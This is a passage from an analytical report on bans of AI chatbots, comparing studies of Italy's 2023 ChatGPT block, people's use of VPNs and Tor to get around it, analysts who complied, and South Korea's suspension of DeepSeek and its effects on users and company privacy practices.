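The two teams define beginners differently, since an account from 2017 was already six years old when the ban began. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to Kreitmeir and Raschky's short window. The short window can't be the whole explanation, because Bonabi and colleagues' own weekly estimates show the largest drop, about 8 per cent, in the first week of the ban, which includes the four days Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The only other week with a detectable drop was the last, which included Italy's Liberation Day. Bonabi and colleagues adjusted for the number of working days, but that would miss differences between countries in how many people took extra days off around Easter or a public holiday.

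The teams also disagree about which alternatives Italians could use during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues give launch dates in the EU that fall after the ban for both chatbots. The dates are more convincing, although Bonabi and colleagues omit Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's technology, from their list of rivals. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code, also kept working. Productivity fell by about 5 per cent in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5 per cent in the others. The difference is within the margin of error, but we would expect a difference in this direction if some developers had switched to Copilot.

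The ban's effect on programmers was therefore probably small, and it is still unclear whether beginners gained or lost.

### Who got around the block, and who complied?

People usually get around a geoblock with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a server in another country so that they appear to be there. Kreitmeir and Raschky used the pattern in other EU countries to estimate how much Italians would have searched Google for VPNs without the ban. Google scores search interest relative to the busiest day, which is set at 100. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, the actual score was 52 points above the estimate, and over the week it averaged about 21 points above.

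They also examined Tor, a network that hides a user's location by passing traffic through several volunteers' computers. Ordinary connections hardly changed, but connections through "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder for a website or network to recognise, rose by about 9 per cent.

The timing makes the ban the likely cause, but searching for a VPN doesn't prove that someone used one, and people use Tor for many purposes. Neither measure shows how many Italians reached ChatGPT. Bao and colleagues describe a small industry in countries with longer restrictions, where people could buy ready-made OpenAI accounts, foreign phone numbers and internet addresses, or pay an intermediary to pass on their questions.

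Some professionals did comply. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, ran AI detectors on financial analysts' reports and found that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. Their earnings forecasts also became fewer and less accurate relative to those of foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The effect was stronger among analysts whose earlier reports had looked AI-assisted, which makes coincidence less likely. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid VPNs on work computers, which may be why analysts behaved differently from people who could install them freely.

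*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), an earlier working paper by the same team, estimated that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by around 9 per cent during the ban. That is a very large effect for a four-week interruption to a four-month-old chatbot. Investors may have been reacting to other news about technology companies, or to the prospect of stricter regulation, rather than to work lost to the ban.

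#### Beyond the EU

Italy's experience is most relevant to sudden blocks on a popular service, such as those that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines imposed on Grok. Some users will probably look for a way around such a block within a day or two. Employees on managed computers are more likely to comply than people at home.

The estimates of lost output apply much less well to other restrictions. In April 2023 few people had built their work around ChatGPT, and those who had could find few substitutes. A block on a single chatbot in 2026 would interrupt more work, but many users could switch to a competitor. People in China have had years to find workarounds and domestic alternatives, so Italy's four-week block is weak evidence of the long-term effect in China. The Italian studies do not apply to Brazil's order against Meta, because it restricted the company's training rather than what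 users could do.

### DeepSeek's users in South Korea

South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek blocked only new downloads, so it could slow the chatbot's growth but gave existing users no reason to stop, apart from the publicity. According to the Associated Press, the privacy commission had no user estimate of its own when it announced the suspension. The market estimate of 1.2 million users dates from January.

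ChatGPT gained users in the same weeks. Asia Business Daily's *"Untrustworthy DeepSeek" Ban Spreads* gives the market tracker Mobile Index's weekly figures for mobile users.

| Week in 2025 | ChatGPT's weekly mobile users in South Korea |
|---|---|
| Around the New Year | About 1.5 million |
| 27 January to 2 February | 1,804,499 |
| 3 to 9 February | 2,025,546 |
| 10 to 16 February | 2,092,797 |

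The newspaper concluded that ChatGPT had benefited from the security concerns about DeepSeek, which is plausible. The suspension itself cannot have caused the increase, because it began on the evening of 15 February, when the last of these weeks was almost over. DeepSeek's fame may also have made Koreans more curious about chatbots in general, since ChatGPT's numbers were already rising alongside DeepSeek's in January.

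### Offices and schools

None of the employers that banned chatbots appears to have published figures on how many staff ignored the rule. The critic who predicted that members of the US Space Force would turn to their own devices may have been right, but nobody seems to have checked. Bao and colleagues cite a November 2023 Salesforce survey in which more than half of people who had adopted generative AI reported using unapproved tools at work. A tool can be unapproved because the employer has no policy, so the survey doesn't show how many people break an explicit ban, though it suggests that official permission doesn't matter much to many employees.

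School systems could have measured part of the effect, because a network filter can record attempts to open a blocked site. New York City and the Australian states do not appear to have published such records from 2023. Even complete records would not have covered ChatGPT use at home, where pupils do most of the work that teachers worried about.

### Bans that changed the company but not its users

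A restriction can achieve its purpose without reducing use. In South Korea, people who already had DeepSeek could keep using it during the suspension, but the company still revised its privacy policy to fit Korean law, as Pakistan Today reported in *DeepSeek AI service reopens to South Korean users after suspension* (2025). The suspension gave DeepSeek a reason to negotiate because the company wanted new customers.

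The harm that worried the Korean commission depended on DeepSeek's conduct rather than the number of downloads. The transfers of prompts to the ByteDance affiliate ended only when DeepSeek stopped them, apparently weeks into the suspension. Lower use would have reduced the transfers but could not have recovered the prompts the affiliate already held.

Italy's ban had a similar weakness, because people who reached ChatGPT through a VPN still gave OpenAI personal data, and OpenAI might not have known they were in Italy. Giving up the chatbot also did not remove what it had already learned about people from the web. To get the ban lifted, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice and tools for objecting to the use of personal data. These were more useful because they were also available to people who had evaded the block or had never used ChatGPT.

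An employer's ban depends heavily on employees obeying it. Maine's moratorium could protect confidential data only if employees stopped pasting it into chatbots. An employee who switched to a personal phone would have caused the same leak, and the state would have been less likely to notice. There appears to be no count of such leaks before and after the moratorium.
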